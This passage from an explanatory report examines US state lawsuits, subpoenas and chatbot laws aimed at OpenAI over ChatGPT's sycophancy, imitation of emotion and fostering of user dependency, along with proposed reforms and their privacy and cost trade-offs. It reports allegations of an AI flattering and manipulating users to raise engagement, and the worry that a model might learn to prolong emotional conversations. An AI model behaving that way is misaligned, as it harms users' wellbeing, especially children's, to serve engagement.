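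### Deception without a false belief

Under Florida law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The state argues that ChatGPT's emotional language and use of "I" falsely represent it as having human characteristics.

That argument applies less easily to users like the pupil, who knows that the helper is a program and would deny that it feels anything. Florida anticipates part of this objection by suggesting that people who know they are talking to a machine may still believe it is truly aware. Some do, but they were a small minority of the heavy ChatGPT users Manoli and colleagues surveyed.

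Florida has other arguments that don't depend on a false belief. A practice can be unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The state also calls the imitation of emotion unconscionable, partly because users must accept OpenAI's terms or go without the product.

Unfairness suits the pupil's situation better, because someone can be harmed by an attachment without being wrong about what they are attached to. But the injury is hard to prove. Kirk and colleagues, for example, detected no effect of warm replies on psychosocial health. A court would also have to weigh the comfort many users report.

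Florida may not need to prove that OpenAI wanted people to become dependent. In its complaint, the state calls sycophancy a feature designed to manipulate users, whereas OpenAI has described its most sycophantic update as a mistake that its tests missed. But under the statute, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, a violation is wilful if the company knew *or should have known* that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI published an estimate of emotional attachment among its users in October 2025, so it would find it hard to plead ignorance about its conduct after that date.

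KIOA's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company concealed serious risks*, a news agency story carried by a radio station, reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT is "a general-purpose tool" that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes, and that the company keeps strengthening its safeguards. Being a general-purpose tool might help OpenAI under a law like New York's. It is a much weaker defence to a consumer protection claim, because consumer protection laws cover general-purpose tools too.

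### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states coordinated the suits and share lawyers, and that long passages are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

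*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accusing ChatGPT of giving dangerous advice "all while pretending to be their fake friend". OpenAI replied that it had built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the entire AI industry, "not just one company".

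Five of the eight states were not among the eleven that had passed chatbot laws by June, and Arizona's governor vetoed a companion chatbot bill that month. So a state without a definition of a companion chatbot can still challenge an assistant's manner in court. However, a lawsuit gives operators little guidance in advance. A school reading Washington's law can see that it should be careful with praise and invitations to return, but nobody knows how much sympathy a court would consider unfair.

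More cases may follow. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) reports that the subpoena demanded records on how the company keeps users engaged, how ChatGPT treats minors and older people, and how sycophantic ChatGPT is. OpenAI said it would engage constructively. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* adds that the company pointed to safeguards that direct people to trusted human contacts.

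State attorneys general sent an earlier letter about sycophantic and delusional replies to makers of both companion apps and general assistants. The recipients included Replika and Character Technologies, as well as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Bloomberg Government reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how AI chatbots affect children. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. A subpoena is a demand for information and does not mean the agency has found that a company broke the law.

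### Regulating what happens over months

Shi and colleagues think SB 243 has two main weaknesses. They consider its definition reasonably broad, but want it to clearly cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They also object that the law deals with single interactions, such as a conversation in which someone mentions suicide. They are concerned about a gradual change in whom people turn to, during which every conversation may look harmless.

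They would turn the notices, the encouragement to talk to other people and the cap on memory described earlier into legal requirements.

Shi and colleagues would also prohibit companies from tying emotional support to measures of engagement, such as time spent or return visits. This would address the problem of the homework supplier that keeps choosing whichever version has longer sessions. The ban would be hard to enforce, however, because a company could stop measuring session length in emotional conversations and still reward it everywhere else. A model that learned to prolong conversations about essays might prolong emotional ones too.

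They also want major platforms to publish independent audits of whether heavy use for emotional support is associated with loneliness or less contact between people. An earlier draft of California's SB 243 required regular outside audits and a published summary, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the final law does not.

Audits would give the public much better information than a count of crisis referrals, especially if they followed the same people over time or compared users who happened to get a warmer version of a model with users who got a cooler one.

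### The price of a wider law

Broader rules would be hardest on small operators. OpenAI can hire people to build a classifier that detects emotional conversations, but a company with five employees and a homework app may not be able to. The small company would also face the same minimum damages. Under SB 243, if fifty pupils each proved an injury from one violation, it would owe at least $50,000 plus legal fees. Shi and colleagues propose audits only for major platforms, but they want notices from every chatbot. It might be fairer to require model developers to supply the classifier with the model, since they know the most about how the model behaves.

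Privacy is a harder problem. A company can't tell users that a conversation has become emotional unless software analyses what they write, and it can't follow a change over months without keeping some record, which conflicts with the wish to limit memory. An operator could store only a weekly count of each pupil's personal conversations and delete their content, but the counts would still show which pupils confide most, and that is sensitive information. Rules for emergencies raise greater privacy concerns. FPF describes a Virginia bill, never enacted, that would have required operators to try to alert emergency services or the police in some high-risk cases.

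The law could also take away support that people value. In 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill than SB 243. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), the bill would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that such broad restrictions might unintentionally ban minors from using chatbots at all. In Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replies that it would still have allowed educational tools.

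Even without a ban, the exemptions can push operators to make their assistants cold. A video-game bot is exempt from SB 243 only if it cannot discuss mental health, and an educational tool is exempt from Washington's law only if it doesn't provide open-ended companionship. The legally safest choice for a school might therefore be to have its tool refuse to discuss anything personal, even with pupils who have nobody else to tell.

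Rules about particular kinds of reply leave more room for kindness. A helper could briefly acknowledge the pupil's quarrel and suggest someone to talk to without doing anything on Washington's list. But Washington also forbids encouraging minors to withhold information from "trusted adults", and the law doesn't define which adults a child should trust. FPF points out that this rule may be difficult to apply when the family is the source of the abuse.
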